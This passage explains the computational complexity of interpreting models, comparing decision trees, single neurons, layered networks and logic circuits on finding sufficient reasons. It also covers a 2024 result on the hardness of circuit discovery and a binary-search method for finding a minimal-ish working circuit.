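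A network with several layers does worst, or ties for worst, in every row of the table. The table gives no overall ranking of the tree and the single neuron, because each is easier on one question. The tree is the standard example of an interpretable model, and tracing a refusal through it is quick. But if the tree is large, a computer may take a very long time to find the shortest sufficient reason for that refusal.

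Boolean circuits, which consist of logic gates, belong in the same column as the layered networks. One ReLU neuron can compute AND, and another, ReLU(1 − a), computes NOT. These two gates are enough to build any Boolean circuit, so a network of about the same size can copy it. A fast way to answer one of these questions for all networks would therefore also work for all circuits, where the question is known to be hard. By this measure, a model made of explicit logic gates has no advantage over a neural network. A tree has an advantage, but it may need a million endpoints to compute what a circuit can compute with 19 gates.

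These results concern the worst case and give little information about the networks and circuits used in practice. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet a solver settled a formula with thousands of variables in two days. Trained networks might be easier than the worst case because training gives them regularities, or harder than most small examples because they are so large, and we can't tell which from the theorems. A sufficient reason also explains only which inputs mattered, not the intermediate steps that mechanistic interpretability aims to find.

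*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines problems such as finding the smallest part of a network that reproduces its behaviour and identifying which parts are necessary for that behaviour. Many of these problems are hard in the worst case, and many stay hard even when features such as the network's depth are small. Many also have no fast method that guarantees even an approximate answer. An automatic search for circuits therefore isn't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network, though it may often come close.

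A more modest goal is easy to reach, which is to find a circuit that gives the right answer on one input and contains at least one component it can't do without. The researcher lists the network's components in any order and removes them from the front of the list. If the answer is right with none removed and wrong with all of them removed, some single removal must change it from right to wrong. Binary search, which repeatedly halves the range containing such a change, finds one in about 20 tests for a million components. The circuit just before that removal works, and the next component on the list is essential to it, but the rest of the circuit may still contain any number of components it doesn't need.
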